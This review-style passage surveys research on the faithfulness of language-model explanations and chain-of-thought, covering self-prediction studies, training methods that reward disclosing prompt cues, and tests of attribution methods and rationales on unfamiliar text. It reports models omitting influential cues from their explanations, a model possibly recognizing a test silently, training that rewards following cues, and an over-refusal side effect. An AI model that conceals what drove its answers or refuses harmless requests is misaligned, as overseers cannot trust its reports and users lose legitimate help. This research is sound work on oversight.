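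Hong and Roth's results suggest the same. When the predictor used Llama's chain-of-thought reasoning to predict the other two models, its accuracy rose by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points when it used those models' own reasoning.

Self-knowledge could mean several things. Most of the models reasoned privately before answering, and the outsider never saw that reasoning, which may explain part of their advantage. It cannot explain all of it, because the Gemma 3 models do not reason this way and still had an advantage. In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may examine their own decision process, or may simply have learned facts about themselves during training.

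A model asked to explain any answer may also cite whatever it would itself consider important. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the case was changed so that the employee had been there longer and had more education, all five predictors got GPT-5.2's new answer right with its own explanation and wrong with Sonnet's. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 that had never answered the question might have stressed the same feature, and its explanation would then be more predictive than Sonnet's without any access to how the answer arose.

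A stricter comparison gives the outsider the same evidence about a model's behaviour as the model itself gets. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each was trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of privileged access.

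This suggests that an outsider could gain some of a model's apparent self-knowledge by watching the model for long enough. It does not refute the finding of Mayne and colleagues, because these were small models answering yes-or-no questions about themselves instead of writing explanations.

### Predictive value and faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. But an explanation can also help for reasons other than faithfulness. The race-based rule that Rudin describes would help an observer predict a model's scores for reoffending, although the model never uses race. An explanation can also correct an observer's tendency to expect too many changes in the model's output.

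Conversely, a faithful explanation, such as a full list of a network's weights, may not help anyone predict the network's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activations. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions of how prompt edits would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when the researchers checked one tool's output for edits that did change the behaviour, it stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

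A low gain is therefore reason to doubt that an explanation is useful, but a high gain is only moderate evidence that it is faithful. That evidence is stronger when the counterfactual inputs separate the stated reason from other likely ones. For example, if a model's rationale for rejecting a loan is low income, an applicant with a higher income and the same postcode is a more informative test than one who differs in both.

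An average gain also hides any harm done by individual explanations. In the example where accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations might correct nine wrong predictions in every hundred and do no harm, or they might correct 15 and make six correct predictions wrong. The normalized gain is 30% in both cases.

A good average does not show that the remaining errors are harmless. In the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when a person's race, sex or age changed than when these stayed the same. But in one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when race and marital status changed, and its explanation had mentioned neither. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure cannot provide the worst-case assurance that safety-critical uses need. The models they tested also had no clear incentive to mislead, so the results may not hold for a model that did.

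Observers who suspect that something in the prompt influenced a model can often test this by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Without a suspected cause they can edit, observers may have little to go on except the model's own explanation. This can happen, for example, when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognized a test.

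## Training networks to give faithful rationales

Camburu and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the human explanations in e-SNLI, using a loss that did not depend on how the networks reached their labels. Researchers cannot use faithful explanations as training targets instead, because no one knows what the faithful explanation of a given answer would be. But they can score any rationale a model writes with a test of faithfulness, and use that score to train the model.

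One approach is to collect rationales that score well and train the model to imitate them. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several rationales for the same answer and training makes the better ones more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rationale's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other rationales in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

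If four of 16 rationales earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The four rewarded rationales have $A=+1.73$ and become more likely, while the other 12 have $A=-0.58$ and become less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

The score depends on the model's behaviour, so researchers have to collect new data for each model. A word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's.

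### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use simulatability as the training signal. Their main experiments add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. The counterfactual input is the same question without the cue. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers the question with and without the cue, reasoning step by step each time.
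2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts what the first model answers without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the reasoning, making up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. The first model trains on the reasoning that led to correct predictions and against the reasoning that did not.

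Apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable, the loss for a question $x$ is

$$\mathcal L=-R\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x)-\lambda R\log\big(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)\big).$$

Here $r^+$ and $y^+$ are the reasoning and answer of a good example, $r^-$ and $y^-$ are those of a bad one, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The weight $R$ is 5 if adding the reasoning to the answer changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

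The model can keep following cues as long as it says so in its reasoning. In one physics question, a comment marked a wrong answer as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote only that this answer was correct. After training, it worked out that doubling the Sun's mass would double its pull on Mars, noted that the marked answer "seems wrong physically", and chose that answer anyway because of the comment.

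Hase and Potts measure success by the geometric mean of the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator flags and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. A simulator that flags nothing therefore scores 0. Training raised this score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On natural language inference, the simulator flagged 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Predictions from the answer alone did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text. The model's accuracy on the questions usually changed by no more than one or two points.

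Some of this ability was present before training. When Hase and Potts described the test in the prompt of another model, Qwen3-235B, its score rose by 11 points without training, compared with 36 points from training. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone. Rewriting reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than ten. On six kinds of cue absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%.

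The improvement also carried over to new subjects. After training on general-knowledge questions, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 55% to 90% on science questions, from 36% to 64% on everyday moral questions and from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions.

The improvement from training did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Even when Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on such cues, its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer. The model had learned its training examples perfectly, so the problem was generalization.

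Gains were also small when a language model wrote the counterfactual questions freely, for example asking about "least" instead of "most". Simulator accuracy rose by about two points, but it did not rise on general-knowledge questions. Training on cues did not help with these freer questions, and training on the freer questions did not help with cues. One possible reason is that the model cannot anticipate what the next question will change. In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the counterfactual question instead of the original, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss.

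### Rewarding mentions that match influence

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) bases its reward on the word-insertion test. An explanation receives a reward of 1 if it mentions an inserted word that changed the decision or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The table shows hypothetical results for 100 inserted words.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
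|---|---|---|
| Word changed the decision | 40 cases, reward 1 | 10 cases, reward 0 |
| Word did not change the decision | 10 cases, reward 0 | 40 cases, reward 1 |

The average reward is 0.80, and the correlation between influence and mention is $(40\times40-10\times10)/50^2=0.60$. A model that mentioned every word, or none, would get an average reward of only 0.50, because half of the words are influential. If 90 of the 100 words had no effect, a model could get 0.90 by mentioning none, so Cheah and colleagues balanced their data.

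The researchers used GRPO with 16 explanations per question to train two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For inserted words, the correlation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they report correlations of 0.66 and 0.61, up from near zero, and as much as 0.69 on datasets outside the training data. The figures for opinions need confirmation because the paper gives the same ones for a different experiment.

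In that other experiment, the models learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the inserted text had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, with correlations of about 0.54 and 0.55 for inserted words, but they still didn't mention the influences they could now detect when explaining their decisions. A model may therefore be able to recognize an influence and still omit it from its explanation unless training also rewards disclosure.

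Training on one kind of insertion helped little with another. Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions after training only on inserted words. Training on opinions did not help it with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how training affected the accuracy of the models' answers.

### Matching stated rules to behaviour

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train models to describe how they behave on a whole class of inputs instead of explaining one answer. The model states a rule in one conversation, such as how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, and responds to a concrete request in another. The reward $\phi$ is high when the rule and the response agree. Training can update the explanations, the behaviour or both:

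$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{behaviour}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

Their first experiment has an exact reward. A model learned to imitate the flips of named, biased coins, but learned to state the bias of only some of them. For other coins, the researchers rewarded it for stating a probability of heads, $q$, that fitted its own $h$ heads and $t$ tails:

$$\phi=h\ln q+t\ln(1-q).$$

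If ten flips give seven heads, a stated bias of 0.7 scores −6.1 and a stated bias of 0.5 scores −6.9. The researchers then tested the model on ten coins that they had left out of this training. $R^2$, which measures how closely the stated biases matched the model's own flips, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten.

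The second experiment is about refusing harmful requests. No formula can determine whether a response follows a written rule, so Llama-3.1-8B judged its own responses several times, each time from the standpoint of a different ethical theory. These judgments tend to agree more when the rule is precise than when it is vague.

The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from another company, to check the results. Gemini predicted, with and without Llama's rule, whether Llama would refuse each of 400 new requests. It also wrote new requests that Llama should refuse according to the rule. A separate benchmark, HarmBench, measured how often attempts to obtain harmful responses succeeded.

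| What training updated | Normalized simulatability gain | Requests refused as the rule implied | Successful HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9% | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations | 81% | 92% | Below 15% |
| Both | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |

Training only the behaviour made the model safer, but its rules remained too vague to help Gemini predict refusals. Scores on a general-knowledge test stayed within about two points of the original. The model refused 10% of harmless requests after behaviour training, compared with 3% after explanation training.

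### Using attributions to write or guide rationales

Three further methods derive their training signal from attributions, but none uses Shapley values, partly because they are slow to compute. *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports that CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, while the paper's LIME-based version takes one.

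Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, use the simplest kind of attribution. They replace each word in turn with a redaction marker and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls. The word whose redaction causes the largest fall becomes the explanation, which they write in three styles: naming the word, redacting it from the text, or replacing it with a word that should reverse the prediction. For "I hate waking up early", the model would learn to name "hate", redact it, or write "I love waking up early".

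Like other methods that hide one word at a time, this one can miss words that are each sufficient for the prediction. If either negative word in "I hate this awful weather" is enough, training could teach the model to name an irrelevant word instead. Doi and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if the edit it implied changed the prediction. Only 30% to 44% of their constructed explanations for short social media posts passed this test, and the models' original explanations did worse, at 9% to 34%.

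After a model with 13 billion parameters was trained on the constructed explanations, its pass rate on these posts rose in all three styles, from 14% to 26% for naming words, from 11% to 20% for redacting them and from 30% to 60% for reversing the prediction. The results were less consistent elsewhere. On natural language inference, for example, the rate for reversals fell from 24% to 19%.

Training on single-word explanations also helped when the model could name several words. Pass rates for named words also rose on tasks outside the training data, by 7 points on natural language inference and 4 points on news topics. Gains from training in the other two styles did not reliably extend to new tasks, but training in one style often improved the others on the same task.

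After training to name words, a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 75% to 53% accuracy on news topics, and the larger model fell from 82% to 60%, although the researchers report no significant drop. Accuracy on the social media posts rose for both models. A model whose predictions have become less stable may also change its prediction more often when any word is deleted. Deleting random words would show how much of a higher pass rate comes from this instability.

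Admoni and colleagues instead choose among explanations that the model has already written. They use LIME to rank the question's words by importance, once for the answer and once for each of five explanations. The explanation whose ranking best matches the answer's becomes the preferred example, and the one whose ranking matches least becomes the rejected example. As with CC-SHAP, masking can distort both rankings in the same way, so training could reward an explanation because its ranking contains the same LIME errors as the answer's.

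The gains were small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.20 on commonsense questions and from 0.12 to 0.15 on easy science questions. Gains were similar on two datasets not used in training. A smaller Llama model hardly improved on the commonsense questions. A later version of the study, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2026), reports better agreement with no loss of task accuracy, and finds that ordinary supervised training on the same data does not achieve comparable gains.

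Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, guide the explanation without training the model at all. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides its score among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the tokens. While the model writes its explanation, they add each question token's relevance $R_i$ to the attention that the model pays to it in three middle layers:

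$$A'_i=A_i+\alpha R_i.$$

If $\alpha$ is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the text becomes repetitive. They set $\alpha$ to 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B and tested the method on 1,000 questions for each of four cues, using only questions where the cue had changed the answer. A language model judged whether each explanation mentioned that the answer relied on the cue.

| Cue | Admitted without guidance | Admitted with guidance |
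|---|---|---|
| Answer from unauthorized access | 8.6% | 15.9% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Professor's opinion | 36.1% | 47.7% |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8% | 10.7% |

Most explanations still left out the cue. When the cue was an answer obtained through unauthorized access, asking the model directly about external hints raised the rate at which it mentioned the cue to 48% without guidance and 62% with it. Guidance also helped on several other question sets and on questions without answer options.

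If relevance propagation highlights the wrong tokens, this method steers the explanation towards them, and the explanation repeats the error in fluent text. The quality of the attributions seems to matter, since replacing them with attention-based scores produced smaller gains. But the test cannot detect cases where the model wrongly says a cue influenced its answer, because it leaves out every question where the cue had no effect. Extra attention to a cue might make the model mention it whether or not it affected the answer.

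### Learning the test instead of the skill

A model might learn to pass a test without becoming more faithful in any other way. This is a realistic worry because Sun found that gains on one measure often do not carry over to others.

Pres and colleagues saw an extreme case during development, when their models often drifted towards the rule "be safe", which is consistent with almost any response and predicts very little. They prevented this with a more structured question, an additional reward and the jury. The training requests must also include some that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that there were almost no refusals for its rules to explain.

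Cheah and colleagues checked whether two simpler tricks, copying more of the input and writing shorter explanations, could account for the gains. The models did not copy more of the input when they correctly mentioned an influential word, so copying does not explain the gains. Their explanations did become shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention a word by accident, but they may also omit context that a reader needs.

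In counterfactual simulation training, the rewriting instructions give a formula: argue for the answer the model would give without the cue, then say that the cue changed it. The low rate of false alarms shows that the model does not apply this formula to every question. However, its failure on cues against an answer suggests that it learned to report only one type of influence.

A test that played no part in training is a stronger check. Self-CTRL has the best result of this kind among the trained models, because its reward came from a jury of Llama judges and its test used Gemini's predictions. Alon and colleagues' method also passed an outside check, a cue test that does not use relevance propagation. Doi and colleagues have weaker evidence. Their models that had learned to name words also became better at reversing predictions with new words. This second task does not involve the redaction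 marker, but its test still counts changed predictions, as the first one does. In Admoni and colleagues' work, cosine similarity, a second measure of agreement between the same attributions, stayed at about 0.08 for the larger model on commonsense questions.

All of these checks rely on outputs. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* instead compares a model's reasoning text with the strategies that interpretability tools detect inside it, and also tries to make the two agree more closely. If the tools are reliable, this comparison could expose a model that predicts its own behaviour well but gives a false account of what causes it.

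### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

Training can also make an explanation accurate by changing the behaviour it describes. For example, a model that refuses every request and says so has explanations consistent with its behaviour. Pres and colleagues had to penalize unnecessary refusals to prevent this, and they warn that their method may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. Even when they updated only the explanations and limited changes to behaviour, attacks on the model succeeded less often, so its behaviour had still changed.

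Hase and Potts found that their weighting of training examples had a similar side effect. Reasoning can get the highest weight as a good example only if the simulator would have mispredicted the model's answer without it, which usually means that the cue changed the answer. Training therefore rewards the model for following cues as well as for admitting it. With a weight of 5, cues influenced large models about as often as before, but higher weights could increase their influence. On two of the four datasets where answers to freely written questions became easier to predict, the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning text.

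Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential, and they never updated those records. They acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old records, but they did not measure this drift.

The distinction is harder to draw for chain-of-thought reasoning because the text can influence the answer. In the physics example, the trained model worked out the right answer before overriding it, but the original model may never have worked it out. The new reasoning could then faithfully describe how the trained model works and still give no information about how the original model reached the same answer.

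This matters little to someone who will use only the trained model and is satisfied with its answers, but a great deal to someone investigating a decision the original model has already made. Alon and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and intervening only after the model has answered. One could also keep the original model for answers and use the trained copy only to explain them. Admoni and colleagues point out that the match is then only approximate, because the model that explains the answer is not the one that gave it.

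## Transfer to new text domains and tasks

Networks in use often process text that differs from their training data. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may have to classify grocery reviews. For attributions, the question is whether a method still finds the words that matter to the network when the text is unfamiliar. For rationales, researchers have mostly asked the more basic question of whether a network trained to write them on one dataset can write sensible ones for another.

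### Attributions on unfamiliar text

The main test for attributions comes from Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, and uses BERT, an early language model. It covers two groups of three datasets. One group has positive and negative reviews: single sentences about films (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and reviews of businesses (Yelp). The other has positive, neutral and negative Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it, without retraining, on that dataset and the other two in its group, for a total of six in-domain tests and twelve out-of-domain ones.

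They compared five attribution methods: attention weights, attention weights multiplied by their gradients ("scaled attention"), the input multiplied by its gradient, Integrated Gradients, and DeepLift, which Lundberg and Lee adapted to make DeepSHAP. None of the five estimates ordinary Shapley values. They used a random ranking as a control.

The scores were versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, rescaled so that higher is better for both. If $R$ is the set of top-ranked words, the rescaled comprehensiveness is

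$$\frac{p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\text{ without }R)}{p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid\text{blank input})},$$

the loss of confidence from removing the top words as a share of the loss from removing everything. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged it over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

The researchers expected the scores to fall on unfamiliar text, but many rose. For the classifier trained on Yelp, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The random ranking scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19 on the same datasets, so DeepLift was 0.04 ahead on each, and its higher scores on SST and IMDB do not by themselves show that it was more faithful there.

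The same pattern appears when the published comprehensiveness scores are averaged over all the tests. The leads in the table are calculated before rounding.

| Ranking | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Lead over random, in-domain | Lead over random, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.22 | – | – |
| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Input × gradient | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
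| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Attention | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Scaled attention | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

A random ranking contains no information about the network, so its higher score must come from the texts or from how the network responds to them. One possible reason is that the network is less confident on unfamiliar text. Suppose a classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.90 on a familiar review, 0.70 on an unfamiliar one and 0.50 on a blank input. If deleting any few words lowers either review's probability by 0.10, dividing that drop by the gap between the review's original probability and the blank input's gives a score of 0.25 for the familiar review and 0.50 for the unfamiliar one. Text length may also matter, since deleting half of a single sentence is different from deleting half of a long review.

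An attribution method's score on new data means little until it is compared with the score of random attribution on the same data and network. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend relying on a method out-of-domain only if it beats the random ranking, and some methods did not. For a classifier trained on instrument reviews and tested on pantry reviews, the random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for attention. Scaled attention beat the random ranking in every test, on both measures.

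The classifiers got worse on unfamiliar text. For example, the IMDB classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 91.1 to 85.8 on SST. This is compatible with scaled attention keeping its lead, because an attribution can correctly identify the words behind a wrong prediction.

The random-ranking control matters just as much when researchers change the network. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on classifiers trained to be more robust. The training penalized large changes in output after small changes to the input, and pushed the network's attention towards the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highly. For a classifier trained on pantry reviews and tested on instrument reviews, the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.20 to 0.50, but that of the random ranking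 rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Integrated Gradients had gone from slightly better than random to slightly worse, and the new classifier could apparently reach its prediction from almost any selection of words. DeepLift rose from 0.15 to 0.82, far more than the control. The comparison is not exact, because the starting figures match those of Chrysostomou and Aletras, who averaged over slightly different shares of the text.

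### Tests since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this test on text with an estimator of Shapley values, so it is unknown whether KernelSHAP, for example, would still outperform random attribution on unfamiliar text. A good result would need cautious interpretation if the test hid words the same way KernelSHAP does. Anyone running the test would also have to choose a new baseline. If the replacements for hidden words come from the film reviews that the network was trained on, the attributions for a grocery review partly explain how it differs from a film review.

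The closest recent work addresses other questions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied SHAP and two other methods to X-rays from hospitals that the networks had not seen in training. They tested whether a map concentrated on the chest indicates a correct prediction. For SHAP, the results were close to chance both at the training hospital and in Vietnam. A map that fails to reveal errors could still correctly show what the network used.

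*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses Shapley values on tabular data to detect when new data differ from old data. This can work even if individual attributions are unfaithful, as long as they change when the data do. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines faithfulness on unfamiliar text, but for explanations of a language model's internal features instead of its input words.

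*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) studied methods that search an image for a small set of influential regions. Insertion and deletion scores fell by up to 40% on unfamiliar images, whereas scores on text often rose. Without a random control, such a fall is as hard to interpret as a rise. Gupta and colleagues also count it as a failure when the regions selected in an unfamiliar bird photograph include irrelevant background. But the network may have relied on the background once it no longer recognized the bird, and a faithful map would then include it.

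*Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a network to use a classifier's attention patterns to predict which tokens matter, then tests it on tasks it was not trained on. The test compares the network's predictions with words that people highlighted, so it measures plausibility. The test also excludes every text that the classifier got wrong, although errors are more common on unfamiliar data and are often what a user wants explained.

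### Rationales beyond e-SNLI

Early results for rationales were poor. Camburu and colleagues applied their predict-then-explain network, trained on e-SNLI, to two other inference datasets, SICK-E and MultiNLI, without further training. SICK-E resembles SNLI in that many of its sentences come from image captions, while MultiNLI covers many genres of written and spoken English. They read the first 100 explanations for each dataset and, where the network had predicted the right label, counted how many were correct.

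| Test data | Label accuracy | Correct explanations, where the label was right |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| SICK-E | 53.54% | 30.64% |
| MultiNLI | 57.16% | 1.92% |

The MultiNLI figure amounts to one correct explanation in 52. The network labelled MultiNLI slightly more accurately than SICK-E, so its accuracy in labelling new data did not indicate whether it could explain them. Its wrong explanations on SICK-E were still generally valid statements on the right topic, whereas those on MultiNLI were mostly nonsense or off-topic. The network had an output vocabulary of only about 12,000 words, because the researchers had replaced any word that occurred fewer than 15 times in their data with a placeholder. That was probably enough for captions about people and dogs, but it would have left out many of the words used in other genres.

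*NILE* did far better on MultiNLI two years later, after training on e-SNLI alone. It uses three copies of GPT-2, each trained to generate an explanation of why one label (entailment, contradiction or neutral) might apply to a pair of sentences. Another network takes the sentences and all three explanations as input and predicts a label, and *NILE* outputs the explanation generated for that label. Three annotators judged the first 100 items.

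| System | Correct labels out of 100 | Correct explanations, where the label was right |
|---|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict, rebuilt on pretrained models | 48 | 47% |
| Label chosen from the sentences alone, matching argument attached | 69 | 69% |
| NILE, two main versions | 63 and 64 | 72% and 71% |

Most of the improvement over 1.92% probably comes from pretraining. An older design from the e-SNLI study reached 47% when the researchers rebuilt it on language models pretrained on text of many genres. The figures are not strictly comparable, because that design generates its explanation before its label, and the annotators and scoring also differed. NILE's own structure added little to the quality of the explanations. The system in the middle row never used its explanations to choose a label, yet its explanations were nearly as good and more of its labels were correct.

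NILE's structure makes it possible to test whether the label depends on the explanations. When the researchers replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label, NILE's accuracy fell from 91% to between 32% and 35%. A version trained without mismatched explanations fell only from about 92% to between 88% and 90%, so its predictions hardly depended on what the explanations said. This test used SNLI, and nobody ran it on MultiNLI. The evidence that NILE's explanations affect its answers is therefore in-domain, while the evidence of transfer is about whether annotators judged the explanations correct.

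### Fifty examples from the new task

Transfer is harder when the task changes as well as the text. In *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations*, Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues (2022) moved from e-SNLI to two commonsense tasks. In WinoGrande, the network decides which of two people or things fills a gap in a sentence. In ComVE, it picks the statement that makes no sense, such as the claim that a fire will cool you if you touch it. Yordanov and colleagues assumed that the new task has thousands of labelled examples but only 50 with explanations, which is realistic because labels are cheaper to collect than explanations.

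The researchers trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, in several orders. Annotators then judged whether each explanation justified the answer. A "yes" scored 100, a "weak yes" 67, a "weak no" 33 and a "no" 0. Only items the model answered correctly counted.

| Training | WinoGrande | ComVE |
|---|---|---|
| New task's labels, then its 50 explanations | 34.7 | 31.4 |
| e-SNLI, then new labels | 8.7 | 28.9 |
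| e-SNLI, then new labels mixed with the 50 explanations | 29.6 | 38.6 |
| e-SNLI with new labels, then the 50 explanations | 44.1 | 40.6 |
| e-SNLI, then new labels, then the 50 explanations | 41.9 | 48.5 |

Training on e-SNLI helped on both tasks, provided that the 50 explanations were used in a separate training stage. When they were mixed with thousands of examples that had only labels, they had too little influence, and the network did worse on WinoGrande than one not trained on e-SNLI. Transfer to WinoGrande almost failed when training included no explanations from that task.

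Even the best scores are below 50, and some of the explanations that earned credit were uninformative. On ComVE, the explanations marked correct either repeated the sensible statement or negated the absurd one. In the fire example, the network generated "The fire will burn you if you touch it", which is true but only restates the answer. On WinoGrande, the networks trained on e-SNLI and the 50 explanations were 54% to 58% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, so many of the rationales that annotators approved there must have justified answers reached more or less by chance.

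### Nineteen datasets

The largest study of this kind, *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025), tests networks on 19 datasets that they had not been trained to explain. Nine test inference, six test whether evidence supports a claim, and four test whether a machine-written summary is consistent with its source document. All fit a premise-hypothesis format, with the evidence or source document as the premise. The texts range from captions of about ten words to news articles of more than 600.

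Yang and colleagues chose to fine-tune the language models T5-Large and OLMo-7B because their training data are public, which made it possible to exclude test datasets that were in that data. The explanations used for fine-tuning came from e-SNLI, where people wrote them, or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where GPT-3 wrote them. They used 1 to 128 examples per class, or the full dataset, and compared random selection with methods that pick ambiguous or varied examples. Some methods also filtered out examples with weak explanations. They trained 704 models in total.

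The human study covered 13 of these models and three of the datasets, one from each task. It used the first 15 correctly labelled items per class for each model, 1,560 in total. Each of 468 crowd workers rated ten explanations, so three workers rated each item. The workers saw the correct label and judged whether the explanation justified it, on the same four-step scale as Yordanov and colleagues.

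The first finding is that a small number of examples is usually enough. The table gives the average human rating, from 0 to 1, for models trained on filtered, varied examples and for models trained on full datasets.

| Model and source of explanations | 128 examples per class | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 0.679 (64 examples) | 0.678 |
| T5, e-FEVER | 0.611 | 0.653 |
| OLMo, e-SNLI | 0.643 | 0.408 |
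| OLMo, e-FEVER | 0.639 | 0.656 |

Full training never raised scores by more than a few hundredths, and with OLMo on e-SNLI it lowered them sharply. Yang and colleagues suspect that so much training on one narrow dataset made the model forget more general abilities.

They also found that the source of the examples matters more than the selection method. Models trained on e-FEVER generally predicted labels better on the new datasets, while those trained on e-SNLI generally wrote better explanations. No selection method consistently beat random choice for label prediction, but filtering out weak explanations improved the explanations the models wrote.

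Covering all 19 datasets required an automatic measure. Of the four tested, the Acceptability score correlated best with the human ratings, at 0.48. It comes from a T5 model with 11 billion parameters trained on people's judgements of explanations for SNLI. Explanations from T5 trained on all of e-SNLI scored an average of 0.44 on inference, 0.29 on fact-checking and 0.20 on summaries, so quality fell as the texts grew longer and less like captions.

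The third finding is that models that predict labels better also tend to have higher Acceptability scores. Yang and colleagues see this as a new perspective on the supposed trade-off between performance and explainability. But the relation is partly built into the measure, which always compares an explanation with the correct label. When a model predicts "contradiction" for a pair that is really an entailment, its explanation will normally support the wrong label and score low. A model with more correct labels would therefore score higher even if its writing were no better.

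The same feature means that explanations can transfer well on this measure without being faithful to the model. Both the Acceptability score and the human ratings measure plausibility, or whether readers accept an explanation. A convincing explanation of a correct answer scores well however the model reached that answer, and even a faithful explanation of a mistake would score badly. Camburu and colleagues note that in SNLI, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise is usually entailed. Suppose a network has learned only this shortcut and is given a pair from a new dataset, "The doctor and the lawyer smiled" and "The doctor smiled". It correctly predicts entailment and writes that if both people smiled, the doctor did. Any reader would accept that explanation. Both the shortcut and the ability to write plausible explanations would have transferred to the new dataset, but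 the explanation would not describe how the network reached its answer.

### Without task-specific training

General language models have largely solved the problem these studies address, because they write fluent explanations for almost any task without an explanation dataset. The nonsensical explanations that Camburu and colleagues saw on MultiNLI are therefore no longer the main obstacle. Small sets of examples are still useful for getting a small model to explain its answers in a fixed style, but they should come from the same domain as the task. Dhaini and colleagues put worked explanations into the prompts of language models and found that explanations from another domain consistently lowered accuracy on the task. Shuffling explanations among questions from the same domain had mixed effects and occasionally helped.

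Out-of-domain data has also become harder to identify. Most developers do not disclose their training data, which may include a test dataset and its explanations. Yang and colleagues avoided larger models partly for this reason.

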